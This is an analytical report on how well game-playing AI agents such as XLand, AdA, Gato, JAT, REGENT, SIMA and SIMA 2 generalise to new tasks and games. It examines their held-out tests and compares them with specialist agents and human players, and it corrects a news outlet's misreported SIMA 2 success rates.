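The agents trained from scratch earned nothing in most of the games. This favors broad training, because the final XLand agent did far better before any practice on a game than a new agent did after 100 million steps. The comparison shows that someone who already has a broadly trained agent can adapt it to a new XLand game much more quickly than they could train another. It doesn't show that broad training requires less training overall, because the fine-tuned agent had already trained for 200 billion steps.

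### AdA and learning during the test

AdA adapts to new games in context, without fine-tuning. The Adaptive Agent Team added hidden rules to XLand. When a rule's condition is met, the objects involved disappear and others may take their place. A goal can require a chain of these changes. Some rules are dead ends that use up an object the agent needs, and up to ten irrelevant objects may be present as distractions. The goals are simpler than in the original XLand, with only one relation each, but the rules expanded the space to more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

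An invented example shows why an agent needs more than one attempt. Suppose three pairs of objects might produce the purple sphere, only one of them works, and each trial leaves time to test one pair. On the first trial, even an ideal agent has only a one-in-three chance. If it remembers what it has tried, its chance rises to two in three on the second trial, and it is certain to succeed on the third. An agent that forgets everything between trials stays at one in three, so the first trial alone can't distinguish the two agents.

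*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tested AdA on 1,000 procedurally generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules were absent from training. A score of 1 matches the best result AdA achieved after fine-tuning on those tasks, which isn't necessarily a perfect score.

| Measure on the test tasks | One trial | Last of 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
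| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The one-trial column is the zero-shot result. AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks but did well on fewer than half. It matched an otherwise identical agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt hadn't made its first attempts worse.

The 13-trial column measures in-context adaptation, after at most nine minutes of play. It is more relevant than the one-trial score when an agent can practise safely, but less relevant when a first mistake would have serious consequences. The 13-trial score counts only the last attempt, so an agent could fail the first twelve trials and still get a full score. AdA never had more than six consecutive trials in training, so its ability to use a longer series was itself a form of generalisation.

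Larger networks improved performance more on later trials than on the first. The team also found that a standard recurrent network, which compresses its past into a running summary, couldn't adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back at stored records of earlier moments did much better.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with more trials, and on this basis the team claimed that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans". The claim is about how fast AdA improved and doesn't mean that it played as well as people. The researchers rescaled the curves so that each kind of player's lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. On that scale, AdA's curve was above the human one. But the rescaling hides differences in skill. If an agent improved from 0.2 to 0.4 over several trials while people improved from 0.5 to 0.9, both rescaled curves would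 run from 0 to 1.

### Whether one generator is broad enough

One objection to all these tests is that the generator fixes too much in advance. Every XLand world uses the same building blocks and the same physics, and the more than $10^{18}$ goals in the original XLand are all combinations of 212 relations. A combination lock with 18 dials has $10^{18}$ settings, but turning a dial is the only skill needed to reach any of them. The size of a task space therefore doesn't show how many different skills its tasks require.

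Stooke and colleagues kept the controls and physics constant so that what an agent learned in one task would be useful in others. They argued that the variety came from everything else. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than $10^{16}$ different floor plans, and there are more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The games range from fetching an object to a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres.

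One of their measures of variety is competitiveness. Of the situations in which at least one player scores, it is the share in which some other player doesn't. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and another wants to be near a yellow pyramid, then both can score, only the first can, or only the second can, so the competitiveness is $2/3$. It is 0 when the players share a goal and 1 in hide and seek. Stooke and colleagues proved that changing which situations a goal rewards can move the competitiveness of a two-player game to practically any value between 0 and 1.

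This answers part of the objection, because cooperating and competing call for different behaviour even when the physics is the same. It doesn't help with unfamiliar physical situations, such as the chasm. Training on a larger pool of tasks improved AdA's test scores, so variety within the generator helped. But AdA's results point to a similar limit, because watching a person do a task first sometimes helped it greatly but couldn't overcome the limits of the tasks it had trained on.

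Test suites that need less computing power have since let other researchers study these questions. XLand-MiniGrid adapts XLand's ideas to a two-dimensional grid, and thousands of copies can run at once on a single graphics processor. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent sees only a small area in front of it and doesn't know the goal or the rules in advance. It gets one reward at the end if it succeeds. A first attempt therefore involves more guesswork than in the original XLand, where the agent knows its goal.

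*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses this suite to test agents that practised on goals they set themselves. The researchers point out that what those goals can refer to affects how hard it is to generalise to the suite's own goals. The same concern applies to XLand, since an agent that has practised only on goals about where things are may be poorly prepared for a goal about something else.

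*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested language models on harder versions of the games they had trained on, which were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Minesweeper. Performance fell as the number of boxes and mines increased. Models trained with meta-reinforcement learning, the approach behind AdA, stayed ahead of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 10% in the hardest Sokoban setting and 5% in the hardest Minesweeper setting. This suggests that learning to adapt helps when a game gets harder, but the rules of both games stayed the same.

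A held-out test can also differ too much from training to be informative. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) took learning algorithms developed on random grid worlds and tried them in ten other environments, including one with a simulated humanoid body. The researchers left these results out of their main comparison because many of the gaps between training and test environments were unrealistically large. When the gap is that large, a low score could mean either that the training was too narrow or that the test was unreasonable.

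## Gato against specialists, on familiar and held-out tasks

XLand varied the worlds and goals but kept the body, controls and physics the same. Gato trained on 604 tasks from around a dozen suites with different bodies, screens and controls, so its results can show whether skills carry over between environments that have little in common. However, most of its published scores are for tasks it trained on, and nearly all its scores on new tasks came after fine-tuning.

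### Turning everything into one sequence

Each kind of data needs its own conversion before it can join Gato's sequence of tokens. Text becomes whole numbers from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. Software cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image network turns each square into one item in the sequence. A button press is already a whole number. A joint angle can take any value, so the software first compresses it with

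$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100|x|+1)}{\ln(25{,}601)},$$

which preserves small differences between small readings while still leaving room for large ones. It then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 upwards, so that they don't clash with the text. A reading of 0.5 becomes 0.387, which falls in bin 710 and enters the sequence as token 32,710.

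Each time step contributes its observations, then a separator, then the action. Gato learns by behaviour cloning, which here means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{l} m_l\,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}),$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. The network never has to predict the next picture, only what the expert did about it. Reed and colleagues kept only recordings that scored at least 80% of the best level the expert had sustained. Even so, copying accurately isn't the same as playing well. They found that prediction error on held-out recordings was a poor guide to the score an agent would get on held-out tasks.

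Starting the sequence with a successful demonstration of the right task makes the network less likely to drift into another task with the same controls. This drift can happen if the network's first movement belongs to the other task, because that movement becomes part of the sequence and makes the next one more likely to belong to that task too.

### Familiar tasks

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where random play is 0% and each task's expert is 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, or about three-quarters. On BabyAI it passed 80% on nearly every level. On Meta-World, a suite of tasks for a simulated robot arm, it passed 80% on 35 of 45 tasks but 90% on only three. It averaged 31% on the 51 standard Atari games. On the DM Control Suite, where the agent balances and moves simulated bodies, it averaged 64% when it received the body's state as numbers and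 26% when it worked from camera images.

The total of 450 depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, the suite that supplied the 3D mazes. It accounts for 254 of the tasks, and Gato averaged 91% on them. But the DeepMind Lab "expert" had trained on only 18 of the levels before the researchers recorded it on all of them. On most levels, then, Gato trained on recordings of an agent that had never trained on that level, so matching the "expert" is easier than the name suggests.

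Comparisons with specialists are more informative:

| Tasks | Gato | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 51 Atari games | At least average human score on 23 | Better than average human on 44 (same size as Gato, Atari only) |
| Meta-World | 87.0% of expert score, 45 tasks | 96.6% success rate, 50 tasks (79 million weights, Meta-World only) |
| Hardest BabyAI level | 75% | 77% and 90% (two models trained on this level alone) |
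| Real robot, stacking familiar shapes | 75.6% success | 74.6% success (stacking only) |

The Atari row comes closest to a controlled experiment, because Gato and the Atari specialist have the same design and the same 1.18 billion weights. The specialist fell short of the average human on seven games, but so did the agents whose recordings it learned from, and it could hardly have done better by copying them. Sharing its weights with hundreds of other tasks made Gato considerably worse at Atari. The comparison doesn't show why. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so Gato may have had too little training on it, the other tasks may have interfered, or the network may have been too small to hold them all. Reed and colleagues favour the last explanation and expect a larger Gato to do better.

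The Meta-World row is a much looser comparison. The two models faced different sets of tasks, and one figure is a share of the expert's score while the other is a success rate. Gato also had access to the simulator's internal state, which the specialist did not. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much performance Gato loses by being a generalist. Still, the specialist handled all 50 tasks with a fifteenth of Gato's weights.

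These comparisons also can't reveal transfer. The scores would look much the same if Gato had stored several hundred unrelated skills side by side.

### Four held-out tasks, all with fine-tuning

To look for transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four control tasks out of training and then fine-tuned on each. They used recordings of 1, 3, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes, drawn from the 2,000 best available. To save computing they used a smaller Gato with 364 million weights. They compared four starting points:

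- a model pretrained on everything except the held-out tasks
- a model pretrained only on the same suite as the new task
- a model pretrained only on text and captioned images
- a model with random weights and no pretraining.

Each score is the best 50-run average the model reached at any point during fine-tuning. This inflates the scores of all four, because the testers picked the best moment after seeing the results, but it shouldn't greatly affect which one scored highest.

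The first task, from the DM Control Suite, was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. Pretraining on all the data worked best, followed by pretraining only on data from the same suite. Pretraining only on text and images gave no benefit over starting from random weights.

In a Meta-World assembly task the order was the same, and the gap between the top two was smaller but held for every amount of data. Here pretraining on text and images was worse than no pretraining. Neither this task nor the pole task involves images, so skill at interpreting them would not have helped.

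The third task, in DeepMind Lab, was to collect green apples and then a gold one. Pretraining on the suite's other levels was enough to approach the maximum reward of 19, which left no room for the remaining data to improve the score. This time, pretraining on text and captioned images did beat starting from random weights. Reed and colleagues suggest that the mazes look natural enough for pretraining on photographs to help.

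On the last task, the Atari game Boxing, the model that started from random weights seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. They cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in visuals, controls and strategy.

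All four results come from fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence of zero-shot transfer. In early trials on new environments, using demonstrations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning didn't help significantly.

### Stacking unfamiliar shapes

A test on a real robot arm is closer to zero-shot. The arm has 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. Gato trained on about 387,000 successful simulated attempts and 15,000 real ones, none of which used the five sets of block shapes in the test. It then made 200 attempts with each set, without fine-tuning. It probably had no demonstration to follow either, because Reed and colleagues cut its context to a single time step so that it could run fast enough to control the arm.

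When stacking blocks in shapes left out of its training, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest. A model trained only to stack blocks, also without the test shapes, succeeded in 49%. The difference is within the uncertainty on Gato's average, which is about three percentage points either way for 1,000 attempts, so there is no sign that training on Atari, mazes or text helped. Gato did generalise to new shapes, but the arm, the cameras and the goal were all familiar.

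Two further experiments allowed fine-tuning. In the first, Gato matched the agent that had supplied its training data after fine-tuning on only 10 recorded episodes with the test shapes, and did better with 100 or 1,000. The second changed the goal from stacking red on blue, the only kind of stacking in the pretraining data, to stacking blue on green. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations by hand in 2 hours and 45 minutes and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

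That is a very large benefit from pretraining, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the pretraining provided it. The obvious candidate is the thousands of examples of the same arm stacking similar blocks. Gato still needed a lot of help with the new task, whereas a person would only need to be told that the colours had changed.

### Whether Gato is more than its experts combined

In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut deliberately plays devil's advocate against Gato. He argues that it compresses many trained agents into one network and is no more general than the collection it copied. He guesses that the network recognises each task suite from its input format and then uses skills it learned more or less separately. On this reading, fine-tuning is quick only when pretraining included closely related tasks, and it does worse than training from scratch when unrelated tasks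 interfere.

Most of the evidence fits. Boxing is a clear case of harm, and the stacking experiments are another that gets less attention. Reed and colleagues compared how models with different pretraining performed on the test shapes in simulation, and the one pretrained only on stacking did best overall. Adding hundreds of other tasks to the pretraining had made the model worse at learning to stack these shapes.

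The pole and assembly tasks fit less well with the idea that Gato is only a collection of separate skills, because in both, pretraining on everything worked better than pretraining on the matching suite alone. Text and images can't explain the difference, since on their own they didn't help with either task. The extra benefit probably came from other control tasks, perhaps ones with other simulated bodies and similar physics. So there was modest transfer between suites in two of the four tasks.

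Four held-out tasks are also very few, as Sourbut complains. Each is the only one from its suite, so Boxing alone represents Atari. Boxing might be unusual for its suite, as might the cart-pole task.

Gato's defenders reply that it was small and had a short memory. Reed and colleagues limited its size so that it could control a real robot without delay, and larger versions scored higher on the training tasks. When they fine-tuned three sizes of Gato on simulated stacking, the larger models generally needed fewer examples. The four held-out tests used only the 364-million-weight version, so they don't show whether pretraining would also have made the full Gato worse at Boxing.

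"Small" is relative, however. Sourbut notes that a well-known earlier method learned Atari games with little more than a million weights per game and no demonstrations. Fifty-one such networks would have around 65 million weights in total, far fewer than Gato. (This also makes "compression" a slightly odd word for what Gato does with Atari.)

The complaint about memory has a stronger basis. In the stacking task, each time step includes two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels, together divided into 128 squares. A context of 1,024 tokens therefore holds fewer than eight steps, or less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt, which is too short to learn a new task from. Experiments with other agents are needed to test whether a longer memory would have been enough.

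### More games and more weights

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) tested transfer within Atari more thoroughly in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. They trained one network of 200 million weights on 41 games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. Their recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, so they included a lot of bad play.

A model that copied such recordings faithfully would often play badly too. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the return, meaning how many points were still to come, before predicting the action. During play, the software picks a return $R$ with probability proportional to

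$$P_\theta(R\mid\text{recent play})\;\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right),\qquad \kappa=10,$$

and then picks an action that fits this return. The first factor favours returns that are plausible in the current position. The second favours high ones: if returns can run from −20 to 100, a return 12 points higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The agent in effect asks what a player heading for a good but believable score would do now.

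Across the 41 training games, the agent reached 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the recorded play it imitated. An agent trained by imitation can therefore outperform its examples. Specialists trained on one game each were still better.

The pretrained models were fine-tuned on one million recorded steps from each held-out game. The decision transformer did best of the methods compared, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones. Every pretrained method beat a standard learning method trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining also helped when that standard method was compared with and without it, which is the fairest test because nothing else differs.

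This weakens the idea that Atari games are too different for any transfer and suggests that the Boxing result may not be typical. It also gives some support to the defenders' argument about size. But a million steps is a lot of practice, and Lee and colleagues say that zero-shot transfer remains an open question. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) continues this work, focusing on the return the agent should aim for.

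### Longer memory and retrieved demonstrations

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduces JAT, an open version of Gato with less than a sixth of its weights. Each time step takes up only two places in the sequence, however large the image, so JAT's context holds 19 times as many steps of an Atari game as Gato's. JAT also works without a demonstration.

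On familiar tasks, JAT averaged 31.1% of expert score on Atari and 62.8% on Meta-World, while Gato averaged 30.9% and 87.0%. Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution with these comparisons because the two teams used different experts. A weak expert is easier to match, and JAT's expert scored about 3,700 in the Atari game Asterix, while one of the strongest published agents scored about 999,000. JAT failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, possibly because it had no demonstration showing which task the arm was supposed to do.

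The paper concentrates on familiar tasks. Its authors add that they know of no work that demonstrates transfer between domains in a generalist agent.

In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) then tested JAT on environments it had never seen. They retrained it without five Meta-World tasks, two simulated bodies and the five Atari games that Lee and colleagues had held out. They compared it with a simple method that requires no training. Given a few demonstrations of the new task, the software finds the recorded moment most like the present one and repeats the action taken then.

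Their own agent, REGENT, builds on this. It retrieves the 19 most similar recorded moments and passes them to a network that has learned, on 145 other environments, how to use such examples. It then mixes the network's choice with plain copying:

$$\pi_{\text{REGENT}}=e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}+\left(1-e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{network}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest recorded moment, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agent has seen exactly this situation in a demonstration, $d$ is 0 and it copies. At a distance of 0.1, copying gets 37% of the weight, and at 0.3 only 5%.

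The scores below are averages over five held-out Meta-World tasks and three held-out Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is expert play.

| Agent | Use of demonstrations from the new task | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| JAT, retrained | None (zero-shot) | 0.019 |
| JAT, retrained on 5 to 10 times more data | None (zero-shot) | 0.040 |
| JAT, retrained | Similar moments placed in context | 0.165 |
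| JAT, more data, better of two fine-tuning methods | Further training | 0.143 |
| Copying the nearest recorded moment | Looked up during play | 0.473 |
| REGENT | Similar moments placed in context | 0.602 |
| REGENT, fine-tuned | Context and further training | 0.633 |

The top two rows are true zero-shot scores for an agent of Gato's type, and they are barely better than random play. More data from the same training environments hardly helped. The fine-tuned JAT score may be an underestimate, because the training was brief, but it was still much worse than the score of a method with no neural network policy.

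These results suggest that a longer context might have helped Gato, but probably only with a change in how it trained. JAT can attend to far more time steps than Gato and still failed in new environments. REGENT's shorter context holds only 20 moments, 19 of them retrieved. Performance seems to depend on whether the examples are relevant to the present situation and whether the network has practised using such examples. JAT, which lacked that practice, improved when given the same retrieved moments but stayed far behind REGENT.

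Much of REGENT's success comes from the demonstrations. Copying alone scored 0.473, so what REGENT learned from other environments added about 0.13. When Sridhar and colleagues removed the copying term, the agent did no better than random play in new environments. Its Atari scores were uneven, above 0.8 in Ms. Pac-Man but below 0.1 in Alien. The average leaves out Space Invaders and StarGunner, where all the methods failed because the games are long.

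The two unfamiliar bodies were even harder. REGENT scored 0.008 on them without fine-tuning, while plain copying scored 0.164, so its training on other bodies hurt its performance, much as earlier training had hurt Gato's in Boxing. All the unseen tasks also came from suites that REGENT had trained on, and Sridhar and colleagues leave entirely new suites to future work.

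## Whole games held out of training: SIMA and SIMA 2

SIMA and SIMA 2 are the first agents in this report to be tested on whole commercial games left out of their training. The controls and the 3D view stayed the same, and most of the games involve walking to objects, picking them up and using tools.

### Leaving out one game at a time

The simplest test of transfer to a new game is to train on ten games and try an eleventh. The trouble is that the answer depends on which game the researchers pick as the eleventh, and an easy choice flatters the agent. Abi Raad and colleagues dealt with this by giving each environment a turn. For Valheim, a survival game set in a world of Norse myth, they compared three agents:

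- the full agent, which trained on Valheim and the other environments
- the zero-shot agent, which trained on the others but not on Valheim
- the specialist, which trained only on Valheim.

They did the same for six more environments. Write $s_i$ for an agent's success rate in environment $i$. The two comparisons are then

$$\text{full score}_i=\frac{s_i(\text{trained on all})}{s_i(\text{trained on } i \text{ only})},\qquad
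\text{zero-shot score}_i=\frac{s_i(\text{trained on all but } i)}{s_i(\text{trained on } i \text{ only})}.$$

Only the zero-shot score measures transfer to a game the agent has never trained on. Neither formula subtracts a floor, which flatters weak agents a little, since some tasks can be completed by accident. (On one set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, an agent that received no instructions still succeeded 11% of the time.)

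The seven environments were three research simulators and four commercial games, with 1,485 tasks in total. Most tasks were short, such as "collect carbon" or "go to your ship". The simulators could check success directly. For the commercial games, the team used both software that reads on-screen messages and human judges, who had each played the game for at least 16 hours. Typically five judges rated each recording. The team told them to fail an attempt if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

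Under these rules, even experienced human players succeeded on only 60% of the No Man's Sky tasks. Some apparently failed because they opened the wrong menu before doing what the instruction asked. SIMA succeeded on 34% of the same tasks, but this is not a held-out result because it had trained on No Man's Sky.

### Where SIMA's skills transferred

The zero-shot agents nearly always beat an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. Abi Raad and colleagues chart the results by environment and don't name the game where transfer was weakest, but they report that the zero-shot agents fell short on skills specific to one game. The agents could follow instructions that make sense in almost any game, such as "go down the hill". They could also pick out an object by its colour and grab it, because colours look the same across games and most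 games use the left mouse button for grabbing.

The specialists had the opposite profile. They were good at their own game's peculiar interactions and weaker on the common skills, presumably because one game's recordings contain fewer examples of them. Two agents can therefore get the same score by succeeding at different things, and the mix of tasks decides which one looks better. Here is an invented example with 20 tasks:

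| Agent | 10 general tasks | 10 game-specific tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 7 | 1 | 8 of 20 |
| Specialist | 2 | 6 | 8 of 20 |

If the testers had chosen 15 general tasks and 5 game-specific ones, the zero-shot agent would have completed about 11 and the specialist about 6, with the same abilities. The zero-shot agent could then have been described as nearly twice as good as the specialist instead of equally good.

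This is a concern for WorldLab, the research simulator where zero-shot performance was especially strong. Its tasks contain a larger share of general skills than the others do, and it runs on the same engine as the other in-house simulators. Some of the WorldLab recordings came from older versions with different physics, which may have put the specialist at a disadvantage. Abi Raad and colleagues point out all three problems.

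The held-out tests also have a data leak. SIMA sees the screen partly through image and video networks pretrained on other data, and the team trained these further on footage from some of its games. When one of those games was held out, the agent had never learned to act in it, but its vision might already have adapted to how the game looks.

Goat Simulator 3 is the exception, because the vision networks had seen no footage from it. The player is a goat that licks and headbutts things in a world with exaggerated physics. The zero-shot agent still did about as well as the specialist, so the transfer can't all have come from vision networks that had seen the game before. However, the specialist is a weak baseline here because the team had relatively few recordings of the game to train it on. To stop it from memorising them, the team tested it at several points in training and kept the best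 version, from 400,000 training steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. That helped the specialist, but it couldn't make up for the missing data.

The team also tried the full agent on two games it had never trained on: Hydroneer, about digging for gold, and Wobbly Life, about doing odd jobs with a floppy body. They looked at its behaviour but published no success rates. SIMA 2 later trained on both games, so they can't serve as held-out tests for the newer agent.

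### What the 67% advantage measures

The full SIMA agent, which had trained on every game in the comparison, outperformed the specialists by 67% on average. This is good evidence that training on many games improves play in each of them, but it doesn't show how well the agent would play a game it hadn't trained on.

The result is still interesting because Gato showed the opposite on Atari, where training one network on hundreds of other tasks as well made it perform much worse there than a specialist of the same size. One plausible reason is that SIMA's environments have far more in common with each other than Gato's do.

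The 67% is also a relative improvement. If a specialist succeeded on 30% of tasks, a 67% improvement would mean the full agent succeeded on about 50%. The average counts each environment's ratio equally, so environments with poor specialists have a large influence on it. Suppose there were only two environments, and the specialist and full agent succeeded on 10% and 30% of tasks in the first, and 60% and 66% in the second. The ratios would be 3.0 and 1.1, so the average improvement would be 105%. But the average success rate would rise from 35% to 48%, a 37% improvement.

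The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The team ran a permutation test in each environment, which repeatedly swaps the two agents' scores at random and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. The resulting probabilities ranged from 0.0002 to 0.036, and all seven results remain statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. However, the tests do not account for luck in training. The full agent's results average three training runs, while each specialist was trained only once and might have scored differently in a second run.

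The team also measured what pretraining contributed by replacing SIMA's pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch. The agent performed clearly worse overall, but in three of the seven environments the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. SIMA 2 depends on pretraining far more than SIMA did.

### How SIMA 2 trained, and how it did in familiar games

SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of human play, cut into short segments with one instruction each, and from the "bridge" examples, which include reasoning written by Gemini. Some bridge examples teach the agent to correct an error or to stand still once it has finished.

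To find tasks for the later reinforcement learning, the team put paid participants into random saved moments of a game and asked them to suggest things to do from there. It kept tasks that a person could finish within the time limit and that a program could check. *SIMA 2* states that this reinforcement learning took place only in the training environments, so the agent had no practice in ASKA or Minecraft when it first entered them.

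The training weakened some of the model's general abilities. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. The team calls these losses modest, though the drop in science seems larger than that. The agent still clearly kept most of what Gemini knew, which matters a great deal in the new games.

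In familiar games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players. The tests started from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were the same, so they measured how the agent handled new situations in known games. It was nearly as good as people at handling objects and using machines, but further behind at gathering resources and at combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, requires approaching from downwind, striking quickly and chasing the deer if it runs.

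"Close to human" needs qualifying even here, because the people had the same time limits as the agent, as short as three seconds for some tasks, and often ran out of time. They did better when the team scored them without the limits.

The comparison with SIMA is also imperfect. SIMA had never trained on Space Engineers, and its main version hadn't trained on Hydroneer or Wobbly Life. Unless the team retrained it for the comparison, some of the games counted as familiar were new to it. The tests themselves had become harder since 2024. Some now require a message to stay on the screen for several seconds, or fail an agent that keeps acting after it has finished. Others give a chain of instructions, and the agent must complete every one. SIMA's 34% in No Man's Sky therefore can't be compared with its scores in these newer tests.

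### ASKA and Minecraft

The team measured success in two held-out environments. ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and gives its inhabitants jobs. MineDojo is a set of tasks in Minecraft. The team used 50 of these tasks, which involve harvesting materials, fighting creatures or making tools, and prepared 15 starting conditions for each.

The held-out game ASKA resembles Valheim, which SIMA 2 trained on. Both are survival games with a Norse setting, in which the player gathers materials, crafts tools and builds shelters. ASKA's villagers are new, and the agent had trouble with its crafting menu, which differs a lot from those in the training games. Minecraft looks less like the training games than ASKA does, but mining and crafting are common in those games too.

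*SIMA 2* presents the scores as a bar chart, so the percentages for the agents below are approximate readings:

| Test | SIMA | SIMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar games | About half SIMA 2's rate | Close to the human rate | Experienced players |
| ASKA | About 3% | About 15% | About 32% (first-time players, 25 tasks) |
| MineDojo | About 1% | About 13% | About 19% (first-time players, 16 tasks) |

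These readings fit the team's statement that SIMA 2 was ahead by "over 10%" in each environment, if that means percentage points. It must, because a 10% relative gain on SIMA's score would be too small to see on a chart.

SIMA 2 is clearly the better agent in new games. In ASKA, SIMA could generally do only the most basic things, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. It had learned about campfires in other games but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 replied that it would look around, spotted a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. It could also find the right button in an unfamiliar menu by reading the labels. The team chose these examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

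SIMA 2 still succeeded in only about one in seven attempts at tasks from the ASKA tests.

In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types. SIMA completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. This is a useful measure of range, but "26 of 50" looks a lot like a success rate of 52%, and it isn't one. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a type to count, an agent that succeeds at a task only 5% of the time has a

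$$1-0.95^{15}\approx 54\%$$

chance of getting credit for it. With an overall success rate of about 13%, SIMA 2 would have succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts at the 26 types and in none at the other 24.

### A misreported success rate

The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports much higher figures for the two new games, with SIMA 2 completing 45 to 75 percent of tasks and SIMA 15 to 30 percent.

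The task counts are enough to show that these figures are wrong for MineDojo, without looking at the chart. If an agent succeeds at only $k$ of $K$ task types, and each type has the same number of attempts, its success rate can't be higher than $k/K$. SIMA succeeded at 2 of 50 types, so its rate can't be above 4%, which rules out 15%. SIMA 2 succeeded at 26 of 50, so its rate can't be above 52%, which rules out 75%. Even 45% would require it to succeed in 87% of its attempts at those 26 types.

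The same shortcut isn't available for ASKA, but the team describes SIMA 2 as approaching the level of first-time players in the new games, and those players succeeded at about 32% of ASKA tasks. That description would not fit an ASKA score of 45% or more.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two charts. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement has one chart of success rates in the training games and, right after it, another for ASKA and MineDojo. The Decoder's figures would make sense as scores for the training games. If that is where they came from, they also show how much SIMA 2's performance dropped in unfamiliar games, where its success rate was a third of the lowest figure in The Decoder's range.

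### What Gemini already knew

SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, but the Gemini model inside it had almost certainly been trained on text saying that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe and that skeletons shoot arrows. The team chose MineDojo partly to test how far SIMA 2 could use Gemini's existing knowledge of how things in Minecraft look and what they are called. The team also suspects that the original SIMA did badly there because it lacked such knowledge and because Minecraft's blocky graphics look so unlike those of the other games.

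Gemini models can know Minecraft well. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents, based on a much newer Gemini model than SIMA 2's, that defeated the game's final dragon in about 27 hours without being given a strategy. They wrote programs that controlled their characters through a software library, whereas SIMA 2 plays from the screen with a mouse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of knowledge and planning than of control, and the smaller, older model inside SIMA 2 presumably knew less about the game.

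ASKA is a better test in this respect because it came out only in June 2024, in an unfinished "early access" version, so Gemini's training data probably contained far less about it. But *SIMA 2* doesn't give the cutoff date for that data, and ASKA had been on sale for about 17 months when Google DeepMind announced the agent. The data could have included some guides or videos about the game. The team could have checked by asking Gemini about the game's recipes and buildings.

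SIMA 2 did about equally well in both games, which is only weak evidence that knowledge of Minecraft was not decisive, since the two sets of tasks could differ in difficulty. First-time players did worse in MineDojo (19%, against 32% in ASKA), which suggests that its tasks were harder and that prior knowledge may have helped SIMA 2 score as well there as in ASKA.

A more basic problem is that the results can't show what the training games contributed. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA in its underlying model, its recordings, its written reasoning and its reinforcement learning, and any of these might explain its lead. Three further comparisons would have helped:

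- **The original Gemini model in ASKA and MineDojo.** The team tested it only in the training environments, where it did very badly, so gameplay training is clearly necessary for competent control. How badly it would do in the new games is unknown.
- **SIMA 2 with fewer training games.** If an agent trained on two games did as well in ASKA as one trained on ten, breadth would matter less than the team hopes.
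- **A specialist trained on ASKA.** SIMA's leave-one-out tests had this yardstick for every environment. Without it, nobody can say whether 15% is a small or a large share of what this kind of agent could achieve with direct training.

In this sense the 2024 experiment was better designed than the 2025 one, even though it tested a much weaker agent.

### The comparison with first-time players

The SIMA 2 team suggests that the agent's ability in a new game is approaching that of a person who has never played it. To test this, the team recruited people who played video games but had no experience of ASKA or Minecraft. The players received written instructions on the controls and main rules, but no advice about particular tasks. Only their first attempts counted because, according to the team, players learn a game's workings and layout within two or three tasks and are then no longer beginners.

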